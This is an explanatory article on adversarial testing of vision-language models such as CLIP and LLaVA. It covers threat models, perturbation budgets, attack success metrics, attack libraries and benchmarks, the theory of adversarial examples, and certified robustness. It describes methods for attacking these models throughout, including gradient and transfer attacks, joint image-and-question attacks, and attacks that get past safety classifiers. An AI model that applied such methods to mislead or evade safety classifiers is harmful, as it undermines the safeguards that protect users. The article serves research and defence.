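# Adversarial testing of vision-language models: methods, evidence and the publication of bypass findings

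## Vision-language models and how adversarial tests of them are built

Vision-language models (VLMs) are AI systems that link images with text. Some match a picture with the caption that fits it best, while others write answers to questions about a picture. People use them to search photo collections, describe scenes, screen uploaded images and help steer robots and vehicles.

Adversarial testing of a VLM means giving it inputs that have been deliberately changed to cause errors, and counting the errors. These inputs are called adversarial examples, and a person usually sees little or no difference between them and the originals. The practice is older than VLMs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a photograph could make a neural network misclassify it, and researchers have since tried the same on most kinds of network that process images.

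An attack success rate, such as 91% of images, means little unless the reader knows which model the testers attacked, how much they could change the input under the test's rules, and what they counted as success.

### How the models join images and text

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known model of the matching kind, in 2021. It has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. One encodes images and the other encodes captions, and both produce embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained the two encoders together on about 400 million captioned images from the web so that an image and its own caption got similar embeddings and mismatched pairs got dissimilar ones.

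To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes one caption for each class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog") and picks the caption whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of the image. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If $f(x)$ is the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t_k)$ the embedding of the caption for class $k$, then

$$\cos(f(x), g(t_k)) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(f(x), g(t_k)).$$

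The value ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) and does not depend on the vectors' lengths. In a toy example with two-number embeddings, an image at (3, 4) and a "cat" caption at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A "car" caption at (4, −3) has a similarity of (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the model predicts "cat". Real CLIP embeddings have several hundred numbers, but the rule is the same.

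CLIP has no built-in list of classes, so a user can create a new classifier by writing new captions, without any labelled training images for it. This is called zero-shot classification. An attacker only needs to alter the image so that its embedding moves away from the right caption and towards any other.

The second design produces text. Engineers attach a vision encoder to a language model through a connecting layer. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, a survey of attacks on VLMs, write the whole as $M = D \circ P \circ E$, where the encoders $E$ run first, followed by a projector $P$ (their name for the connecting layer) and a decoder $D$, which in the larger models is a language model. In LLaVA, an open model from 2023, the vision encoder cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes one vector for each. A picture 224 pixels wide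 and high gives 16 × 16 = 256 squares. The connecting layer, here a single matrix multiplication, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the 256 converted vectors alongside the user's question and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time.

Dai and colleagues list the models that attack studies commonly choose as targets, among them these:

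| Model | Vision encoder | Connecting layer | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | ViT-L/14 | linear layer | Vicuna |
| MiniGPT-4 | ViT-g/14 | linear layer | Vicuna |
| InstructBLIP | ViT-g/14 | Q-Former | Vicuna |
| OpenFlamingo | ViT-L/14 | cross-attention | MPT, RedPajama |
| GPT-4V | not public | not public | GPT-4 |

ViT stands for Vision Transformer, and the number after the slash is the width in pixels of each square the image is divided into. A Q-Former is a small network that condenses the image vectors into a smaller, fixed number of vectors. With cross-attention, extra layers in the language model use the image vectors as the model generates text.

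The seven open models in the survey's full list use only two encoder designs, ViT-L/14 and ViT-g/14. This matters because developers often reuse pretrained encoders and inherit their weaknesses, as Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*. When an image misleads the encoder, the encoder passes wrong vectors to the rest of the model. According to Dai and colleagues, most attacks on the larger VLMs target the encoder or the connecting layer rather than the language model. The open models in the table all date from 2023, so a failure rate from one of them does not necessarily apply to newer systems.

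### Threat models and perturbation budgets

Every test makes assumptions about the attacker, and a good test includes an explicit statement of them, which security researchers call a threat model. It sets out the attacker's goal, their knowledge of the system and their capability, meaning what they can change and by how much.

Goals come in two basic forms. In an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. In a targeted attack the output has to be one that the attacker chose beforehand. If the picture shows a stop sign, "a red balloon" is a success for an untargeted attack and a failure for a targeted one that aims at "a speed limit sign". Written as optimisation problems, following Jain and colleagues, the two are

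$$\text{untargeted:}\ \max_{\delta} L(F(x+\delta), y_{\text{true}}) \qquad \text{targeted:}\ \min_{\delta} L(F(x+\delta), y_{\text{target}}),$$

both subject to $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the original image and $\delta$ the change that the attacker adds to it. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from a given answer. So the untargeted attacker pushes the output away from the truth and the targeted attacker pulls it towards one particular falsehood. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, as long as the target differs from the truth, and a targeted success rate can therefore never exceed the untargeted rate for the same set of attacked images.

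Jain and colleagues sort attacks into four groups by aim: making the output incorrect, getting past safety rules, controlling which instructions the model follows, and planting faults during training. Dai and colleagues add attacks that aim only to raise the cost of running the model.

An attacker's knowledge of a model depends on their access to it. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether a small increase in each colour value of the image would raise or lower the loss. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Dai and colleagues describe two ways to work under that limit. The attacker can send many queries and adjust the input after each reply, or can use a transfer attack, which means building the adversarial example on an accessible substitute, called the surrogate model, and then trying it on the target. A gray-box attacker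 knows part of the system, such as which vision encoder a product uses.

The attacker's capability is usually defined by a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the size of the change. A computer stores each pixel as three colour values (red, green, blue) from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 means that each value may move by at most 8 steps. If a pixel has red 200, green 120 and blue 4, the attacker may set red from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128, and blue from 0 to 12, since no value can fall below zero. That leaves 17 × 17 × 13 = 3,757 possible colours for this pixel, all close to the original. Many programs rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, in which case the red value becomes 0.784 and the budget becomes 0.0314.

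This change is very small for a single pixel, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the direction that does the most damage. At 1/255, another common setting, each value has only three options, so our pixel has 27 possible colours. Results at 1/255 and at 8/255 come from very different tests, even if the papers reporting them both describe the changes as imperceptible.

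The cap on each separate value limits the L∞ norm of the change. The L0 norm instead counts how many values the attacker changed, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A change that stays within the limit for one norm can exceed the limit for another. For example, changing every value of a 32-by-32 image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 that one standard L2 test allows.

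All of these norms are imperfect proxies for whether a person would notice a change. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel exceeds the budget even though nobody would see it, while some changes within the budget are visible on a plain background. Researchers keep using the norms mainly because they are easy to compute and enforce.

### The parts of a test framework

A test framework is a fixed combination of a model, data, a method for producing perturbations, a budget, a scorer and a report. Others can then repeat the measurement, or change one part and see what difference it makes.

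*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an overview of defences for CLIP, uses a typical set-up. It tests CLIP with a ViT-B/32 encoder on nine image collections, which cover everyday objects, scenes, textures and satellite pictures, as well as finer categories such as breeds of pet and types of aircraft. It perturbs the images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, a standard white-box procedure that follows the gradient in small steps, and the perturbation budget is 1/255. The scorer compares the predicted class with the true label. The overview holds all of this constant while comparing six defences with an undefended CLIP, so it can attribute differences in the results to the defences.

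Small choices in the set-up can still distort the result, such as the point at which the tester enforces the budget. CLIP's software resizes each picture and then normalises it, which includes dividing every colour value by roughly 0.27. If a tester applies a limit of 8/255 after that division instead of before it, the attacker can change each original colour value by only about 2/255, and the model looks much sturdier than it is. Careful testers therefore report whether they applied the limit before or after normalisation.

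Scoring is easy when the output is a class but harder when it is free text, because "a kitten on a sofa" and "a small cat, indoors" are both right. Testers then look for keywords, compare embeddings, ask people, or have another language model judge the answers. In tests of safety rules, the judge is part of how the test is defined. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on VLMs, defines such a test by four parts: categories of sensitive content, behaviours, attacks and a judge. The judge takes the model's response and the behaviour the attacker wanted, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. This scheme has no separate perturbation budget. An attacker who can write a new prompt or supply a new picture may have no original to stay close to, so ASR from such a test and ASR at a perturbation budget of 8/255 measure different things.

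The report is the part of a test that testers most easily neglect. If the judge is a commercial language model and its owner updates it, the same responses can get different scores a few months later. *VisInject* (2026), an evaluation of adversarial images on VLMs, shows how a report can make scoring repeatable. Its public release includes the 6,615 response pairs with their scores, 100 human-labelled pairs, and stored verdicts that let others replay the scoring without calling the judge again. It also includes a file that records the exact version of the judge model, a digital fingerprint of the scoring instructions, and how well the judge agreed with the human labels.

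### One image, then a hundred

Suppose a tester wants to know how robust CLIP is to image perturbations of up to 8/255. The numbers in this example are made up but realistic. The first picture shows a cat, and the captions are for "cat", "dog" and "car".

The tester resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and runs it through the vision encoder. The embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the cat caption, 0.24 with the dog caption and 0.19 with the car caption. CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor (about 100 in the released models) before converting them to probabilities, so these small gaps give "cat" a probability of 99.3%. The prediction is correct, so the picture counts towards clean accuracy.

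The tester starts the attack by computing the gradient of the loss for every colour value and moving each value 2 steps in the direction that makes "cat" less likely. For example, a red value of 200 becomes 202. The program repeats this ten times, recomputing the gradients each time. After four moves the red value has reached 208, and if the gradient pushes it further, the program resets it to 208 because the budget allows a change of at most 8 steps. The tester then runs the altered picture through the model. The similarities are now 0.22 for "cat", 0.26 for "dog" and 0.19 for "car", and the model assigns 98% to "dog". The scorer checks that every value is within the budget and records an error. This result is a success for an untargeted attack but would be a failure for a targeted attack aimed at "car".

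The tester does the same for 100 pictures. On the unchanged pictures the model is right 90 times. The attack turns 54 of those 90 answers into wrong ones and leaves 36 right. Three figures follow:

- Clean accuracy is 90/100 = 90%.
- Robust accuracy, the share of correct answers under attack, is 36/100 = 36%. The 10 pictures that the model got wrong from the start count as errors here too.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is 54/90 = 60%, if only pictures that the model first got right count as attacked.

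With these definitions, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR), or 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Another study might divide the 54 successful attacks by all 100 pictures and report an ASR of 54%. A third might count every wrong answer after the attack, including the 10 original errors, and report 64%. If the attack was targeted and only 27 of the 90 pictures were assigned to the chosen class, ASR would be 30%. All of these figures can describe the same run, so an ASR is of little use without its definition.

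A real run looks much the same. In *RobustBench*, which describes a public benchmark for image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give the log of a quick test on 50 small photographs. The classifier's makers had trained it on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Before any attack, it got 46 of the 50 right (92%). One attack at 8/255 turned 19 of the 46 into errors, and a second attack turned one more of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct answers, a robust accuracy of 52% and an ASR of 20/46, or 43%. A simpler attack on the same 50 photographs had left a robust accuracy of 58%. Robust accuracy depends on which attacks the testers tried, and a better attack can only lower it.

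The same classifier's official robust accuracy is 59.53%, measured with a fuller and stronger set of attacks. This is higher than 52% even though the attacks were stronger, probably because the 52% comes from only 50 pictures. The standard error for a sample that small is about 7 percentage points, so the two figures are compatible. With the 100 pictures in the made-up example above, it would still be nearly 5 points. Comparing models that differ by two or three points takes far more images than that.

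### Libraries, leaderboards and frameworks for VLMs

Hardly anyone writes every part of such a test from scratch. The available tools differ mostly in how many choices they leave to the user.

Attack libraries make the fewest choices for the user. They supply perturbation methods as ready-made code, and the user provides the model, the data and the perturbation budget. Foolbox is a Python library for attacking networks built in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, the three main programming frameworks for neural networks. The example on its project page runs one attack at eight budgets from 0 to 1.0. Both ends of that range help check the attack. At 0, accuracy should equal the model's accuracy on clean images. At 1.0, the attacker may replace the whole image, so the attack has a fault if accuracy does not collapse. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) covers more types of attack and data. LF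 AI & Data's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20* page lists four kinds of threat: evasion (changing inputs at test time), poisoning (corrupting training data), extraction (copying a model through its outputs) and inference (recovering information about the training data). ART handles audio, video and tables as well as images.

Both libraries work on CLIP with little effort, because a tester can treat CLIP's caption similarity scores as ordinary class scores. For a model that writes free text, the tester also has to decide which loss the attack should optimize and supply a scorer for the answers.

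Foolbox is close to dormant. PyUp, a Python package tracker, dates version 3.3.4 to 4 March 2024. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, still listed that version as the latest release and counted no commits in the preceding year, although Foolbox had been downloaded about 13,800 times in the previous month. Its developers test it against versions of PyTorch and JAX that are years old. ART is better maintained. The Linux Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* status page lists it as active, with three maintainers who can approve changes, but marks it down for slow development. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page gave version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest in June 2026. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry, one component in versions up to 1.20.1 loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file can run code on the tester's machine.

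RobustBench, a standard benchmark, fixes the data, the budget and the attack instead of leaving them to the user, and ranks the models that people submit. Its attack, AutoAttack, combines several attacks and needs no manual tuning. Croce and colleagues generally accept only defences that have non-zero gradients, work without randomness and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the errors. The benchmark therefore does not cover some designs that people use.

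In April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255. The undefended classifier at the bottom of the table had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for them. The second-place model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack fitted more closely to the model reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

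A leaderboard measures robustness only under its own threat model. Croce and colleagues show this with artificial fog, which falls outside the 8/255 budget. On 1,000 foggy pictures, the undefended classifier got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption. But a buyer who treated the leaderboard as a general measure of reliability would have chosen a classifier that does worse in fog than the undefended one.

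RobustBench has also slowed down. As of September 2025, Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to its code on 31 March 2025, and in April 2026 the newest entries on its CIFAR-10 table were from 2024. More importantly, the table ranks plain image classifiers, so a high place on it is not evidence of how robust a model that answers questions about pictures would be.

Frameworks made for VLMs try to fill that gap and add features that image benchmarks lack. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) presents CrossVLAD, a benchmark for models that do several vision-language tasks on request. It measures whether an attack changes the apparent identity of one object consistently across the tasks. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework, built at Hewlett Packard Labs, that changes the image and the question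 together.

The method works in two stages. First, the researchers train a surrogate model that turns an image and a question into one joint embedding, while a second encoder produces an embedding of the answer. Training moves the two embeddings closer together when the answer belongs to the image and question, and further apart when it does not. In the attack stage, the program searches for changes to the image and question that lower the cosine similarity between the joint embedding and the embedding of the right answer. The image may change by up to 8/255. The wording of the question may also change, with separate penalties for clumsy language and for drifting from the original meaning. The researchers then test the altered pairs on three openly available models (ViLT, BLIP and GIT). This is a transfer attack because the search did not use those models.

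Ramesh Babu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each of two datasets, one of questions about pictures and one of visual reasoning, and used only samples that all the target models had first answered correctly. They compared their ASR with that of earlier methods, of which VLAttack was the strongest:

| Target model | Questions: new method | Questions: VLAttack | Reasoning: new method | Reasoning: VLAttack |
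|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 94.3% | 78.05% | 73.32% | 66.65% |
| BLIP | 91.0% | 48.78% | 58.45% | 52.66% |
| GIT | 80.43% | 78.82% | 54.54% | 41.78% |

Attacks on one input alone did much worse. On BLIP, the best image-only method reached 25.04% on the question dataset and the best text-only method reached 21.04%. These results fit the idea that changing both inputs makes an attack stronger, but they do not isolate that effect, because the single-input attacks are different methods by other people and the paper does not report running the new method on the image alone.

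The results show that an attacker without access to these three models can make them change most of their answers, but some of the changed answers may not be errors. The framework counts any changed answer as a success, even though the question has also changed and the new answer may sometimes be right for the new wording. The penalty on changes in meaning reduces that risk, but the paper reports no check by human readers. The success rates are also highest on ViLT, whose architecture closely resembles the surrogate's, so a less similar target might be harder to attack. The ASR cannot be converted into a robust accuracy for the whole dataset, because the researchers kept only samples that every model got right.

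The paper's comparison with VLAttack mixes relative differences with percentage points. The 21 percent lead on ViLT for the question dataset is a relative difference (94.3 against 78.05, or 16 percentage points). The 59 percent lead over an older method, given in the same sentence, is in percentage points. The paper also names one target as InstructBLIP in its abstract and as BLIP in its results. Neither slip changes the overall picture, but anyone repeating the test would have to ask the researchers which model to download.

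### What the literature covers

Studies like this one have multiplied quickly. Dai and colleagues found about 2,670 papers from 2024 alone when they searched Google Scholar for attacks on VLMs, though such a count includes many papers that only touch on the subject. The survey by Jain and colleagues is far more selective and gives the best available breakdown. They describe 65 works on attacks and vulnerabilities in detail. Of these, 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio, with some overlap. The other 7 use no visual input.

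The attacker has black-box access in 36 of the 65 works, white-box access in 16, gray-box access in 4, and a mix of access levels in 9. The attacks aim to make outputs incorrect in 20 works, get past safety rules in 21, take control of the model's instructions in 14, and tamper with training in 11 (one work counts twice).

These paper counts depend on the rules for inclusion. Jain and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work in English on systems with a language model at their core. The 65 papers therefore exclude attacks on CLIP used purely as a classifier, preprints, and the internal tests of AI companies. The 36 black-box works are not necessarily all attacks on commercial products, because "black-box" describes what the attacker uses. The label also covers studies in which anyone could download the target, such as the one by Ramesh Babu and colleagues.

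## Theory: why small image changes mislead models and what can be proved

In the worked example above, an attack changed a model's answer from "cat" to "dog" without changing any colour value by more than 8 out of 255. Researchers have offered several explanations for why such small changes can mislead a model. They have also found ways to prove, for a given image, that no change below a certain size can alter the answer.

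### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that small image changes mislead neural networks because the networks behave too much like linear models, which multiply each input value by a weight and add up the results. Early speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Take a linear model with weights $w$ and $n$ input values. Its score for an image $x$ is $w \cdot x$, so a change $\eta$ shifts the score by $w \cdot \eta$. An attacker with budget ε does best by moving every value by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have a mean size of $m$, the shift is

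$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n.$$

A 224-by-224 image has 150,528 colour values. If the mean weight size is 0.01 and ε = 4/255, the score shifts by (4/255) × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 23.6, although each value contributes less than 0.0002 on average. In the earlier example, "cat" led "dog" by only 5 points on CLIP's scale. The weight of 0.01 is an assumed round number, not a measurement of CLIP, so the comparison only illustrates how fast the sum grows.

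Random noise of the same strength has very little effect because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. If every value moves up or down by ε at random and all weights have the same size, the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, here about 0.06. This is 388 times smaller than the attacker's shift, which helps explain why a model can handle a grainy photograph and still fail under attack.

For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the fixed weights. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which needs a single gradient computation:

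$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong. This limit is large, about 64 steps out of 255, but people can still read the digits. Training the deeper network on random noise of the same size hardly helped, as it still got 86.2% or 90.4% wrong, depending on the kind of noise. Adversarial training cut its error rate to 17.9%.

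The success of such a crude attack is good evidence that networks are close to linear over these distances. But the argument takes the weights as given and doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. It also doesn't imply that bigger images are always easier to attack, since the weights may shrink as $n$ grows. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can in principle represent functions that resist these attacks, although training doesn't usually find them.

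### Features that predict the class but break easily

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer to the question of where the weights come from. They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ that a model can compute from an image. With two classes, written $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the class, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

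$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Non-robust features meet only the first condition. For instance, a texture might be more common in photographs of cats but so faint that an attacker can overwrite it. Training a model only for accuracy does not discourage it from using that texture.

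Their best-known experiment tested this directly. They slightly altered small photographs so that a trained network assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". Yet a new network trained on it did far better than guessing on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Only the alterations connected the training pictures to their new labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also predict the class in real photographs. This would also explain transfer attacks, since models trained on similar data would learn the same fragile patterns.

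The account doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran later constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing that worked on real pictures. Some attacks apparently exploit patterns in the data, while others exploit quirks of a particular model.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bears on the question less directly. It compares standard CLIP with FARE, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial examples, by moving parts of FARE into standard CLIP one by one, starting at the input. Under attack at 4/255 on one image collection, standard CLIP's accuracy was 0%. Replacing its first layer raised accuracy to 55.0%, and replacing the next attention module as well raised it to 80.7%. FARE's first layer strengthens coarse shapes and weakens fine detail. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, swapping in the early layers also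 lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures.

One would expect this pattern if fine detail is useful but fragile. However, Nie and colleagues didn't test whether the discarded detail predicts the class by itself. The linear argument also fits their result about as well, because a layer that weakens fine detail also shrinks the sum that an attacker can build up. The two accounts are compatible, since the linear argument describes how small changes add up and the fragile-detail account describes why a trained model is sensitive to them.

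### Images change in small steps, words don't

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". An attacker can compute which direction in the embedding space would do the most damage, but the nearest real word in that direction may be far away or ruin the sentence, so attackers have to try out substitutions. With an image, the gradient shows directly which way to adjust every colour value. Connecting a vision encoder to a language model therefore gives attackers an input they can adjust much more finely than text.

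Text is vulnerable too. In Ramesh Babu and colleagues' tests, the best text-only attack on BLIP did nearly as well as the best image-only one. A single word can also carry a lot of meaning. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that changing one or two tokens was often enough to switch a safety classifier between "safe" and "unsafe". One replaced word and an image budget of 8/255 have no common scale, so comparisons between text and image attacks are always rough.

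### What the shared embedding space adds

In CLIP, the captions determine where one class ends and the next begins. Suppose an image has similarity $s_y$ with its own caption and $s_k$ with a rival one, and the two captions have similarity ρ with each other. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive how close an embedding on the boundary can be to that of the image. Written as an angle θ, their result is

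$$\sin\theta = \frac{s_y - s_k}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The cat picture had similarities of 0.29 with "cat" and 0.24 with "dog". If the two captions have a similarity of 0.9 (a made-up but plausible value), then sin θ = 0.05/0.447 = 0.112, so the attacker only has to turn the image's embedding by about 6.4 degrees in the right direction. Each caption the user adds can bring the nearest boundary closer but never move it further away, so an image that is hard to attack with three captions may be easy to attack with a thousand.

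The shared embedding space also makes targeted attacks easy. An attacker can pick any text, compute its embedding and alter an image so that its embedding moves towards the text's, even if the two are unrelated. Jain and colleagues list such "adversarial illusions" among the weaknesses specific to multimodal models.

A misled encoder can badly affect a model's written answers. Xia and colleagues attacked only the encoder of LLaVA-1.5, with full access and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered images fell to 0.385. The share of captions that still matched the original description fell from 92% to 1%, although the language model was unchanged. The test used only 100 images, but that is enough to detect a drop this large.

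### Randomized smoothing

When an attack on an image fails, the model may be robust there, or the attack may have been too weak. A certificate settles the matter for changes up to a stated size. The most widely used method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It replaces a classifier with a vote over many noisy copies of the input. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, restate the procedure:

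1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, do this for a small batch of copies, and classify them. The most common class, say "cat", becomes the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger fresh batch, often 10,000 copies or more, and count the votes for "cat".
3. Compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the true share of "cat" votes. If 9,090 of 10,000 copies come out as "cat", the true share is at least about 0.90 with 99.9% confidence.
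4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return "cat" and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

With $p_B$ as an upper bound on the share of the runner-up class, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ = 1.28, because 90% of normally distributed values lie below 1.28 standard deviations. For σ = 0.25, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is (0.25/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. No change with a Euclidean (L2) length below 0.32 can alter the result of the vote.

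This is because the noisy copies of an image largely overlap with those of a slightly altered image. If the attacker moves the image by a distance $r$, the share of "cat" votes cannot fall below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In the example, this lower bound is 81% at a distance of 0.1 and falls to 50% at 0.32, where the guarantee ends. The proof holds for any network, and the worst case is a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary.

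The certified radius of 0.32 is small compared with the budgets in common use. Changing all 150,528 values by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1, which is 19 times the certified radius. A distance of 0.32 spread evenly over the image changes each value by about a fifth of one colour step. Nirala and colleagues say that certificates for norms other than L2 generally shrink as inputs get larger, until they are too small to use.

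More noise gives larger radii, up to a point. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the share that agrees is 0.9993 at 99.9% confidence, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. A radius of 6.1 would require a σ of 1.9 on colour values that run from 0 to 1, and that much noise would hide almost all of the picture.

The certificate also applies only to the vote, so a company that wants the guarantee has to run the noisy copies for every image it classifies. The guarantee is that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

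### Certificates for VLMs

CLIP is harder to certify in practice because every new set of captions makes a new classifier that needs its own certificates. The embeddings of the noisy image copies don't depend on the captions, so Nirala and colleagues stored these embeddings and reused them to certify new captions 46 times as fast on ImageNet. A variant that approximates the embeddings was 137 times as fast as the standard method, but it doesn't give a proof.

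Ordinary VLMs also classify noisy images badly, which keeps $p_A$ low. In *PromptSmooth*, Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues tuned the text prompts of CLIP-type medical models without changing the networks, using 16 labelled examples per class with noise added. Xia and colleagues put a small noise-removing network in front of a frozen vision encoder and a correcting network behind it. They certified that the embedding's cosine similarity with the original stays above a computed bound for all changes up to a given size. They then used that bound and the boundary angle above to certify the label.

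The table gives certified accuracy at three radii. PLIP is a CLIP-type model for tissue slides, and SigLIP 2 is a newer image-text matching model from Google.

| Work | Model and task | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hussein and colleagues | PLIP unadapted, colon tissue, 9 classes | 38.2% | 20.8% | 11.0% |
| Hussein and colleagues | PLIP with tuned prompts, same task | 67.6% | 52.2% | 26.4% |
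| Xia and colleagues | CLIP, 50 ImageNet classes | 79.0% | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Xia and colleagues | SigLIP 2, 50 ImageNet classes | 85.6% | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Xia and colleagues | CLIP, finding the right caption (σ = 0.25) | 10.8% | 9.3% | not given |
| Xia and colleagues | SigLIP 2, finding the right caption (σ = 0.25) | 20.6% | 16.0% | not given |

The 11.0% for unadapted PLIP is about what guessing among nine classes would give. Under heavy noise the model probably gives nearly every slide the same label, and a label that never changes counts as perfectly robust. Hussein and colleagues also picked the best of four noise levels for each radius, so no single set-up achieves a whole row of their results.

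They report even higher figures, 81.0% at a radius of 0.25 and 48.4% at 1.0, for a version that tunes the prompts again on each test image. These figures deserve caution because the theorem covers a fixed classifier, and here an altered image would lead to different prompts and so to a different classifier. The figures in the table don't have this problem.

Certified accuracy is high on ImageNet, but with a classification layer trained on just 50 classes. It falls sharply when the model has to find the right caption among those of 5,000 photographs, a task closer to how people use these models. Many captions in a collection like this are nearly interchangeable, so the angles to the nearest decision boundary are very small.

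A model's true robustness lies between the certified figure, which is too low, and the figure measured by attacks, which is too high. For CLIP's embeddings with σ = 0.5, Xia and colleagues could certify a similarity above 0.5 for 37.2% of images at a distance of 0.5. Their strongest attack at that distance pushed none of the images below 0.5, so the true share is somewhere between 37.2% and 100%.

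Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify robustness to changes in meaning rather than changes in pixels. They take two captions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", and rotate the image's embedding in the plane that the two caption embeddings span. The boundaries between captions have an exact formula, so they can compute where the prediction changes. For one gyoza image, the prediction stays "gyoza" until the rotation is 77% of the way to "triangular", then becomes "samosa". The certificate does not cover pixel attacks, and it is informative only to the extent that the rotated embedding resembles that of a real triangular gyoza.

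Delattre and colleagues certify the safety classifier LLaVA-Guard against changes to the image and text together. They study cases where the image and the text each pass as safe but the combination doesn't. Separate certificates for the two inputs don't protect against this, since an attacker can stay within both limits and still flip the joint decision. Their joint certificate has an average image radius of 3.76 when the attacker may also append one token to the text.

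Most of this large improvement over the radii above comes from the decision rule. The smoothed classifier labels an input unsafe if the share of noisy copies flagged exceeds 0.000046 (about one in 22,000), rather than one half. With σ = 1, an input flagged in half its noisy copies has a radius of 0 under majority voting and 3.91 under this rule. The lower threshold also raises the risk of false alarms on harmless inputs. The average covers only 100 examples, each of which at least one of the compared methods could certify. With three appended tokens and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% at best, and one input took about 500 seconds on a high-end graphics processor.

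### Why written answers are harder to certify

Smoothing requires classes to vote on, which free text doesn't have. If every distinct answer counts as its own class, 20-token answers from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens give about 10⁹⁰ classes. Differently worded answers with the same meaning would split the vote, so no answer would get a majority and the method would abstain.

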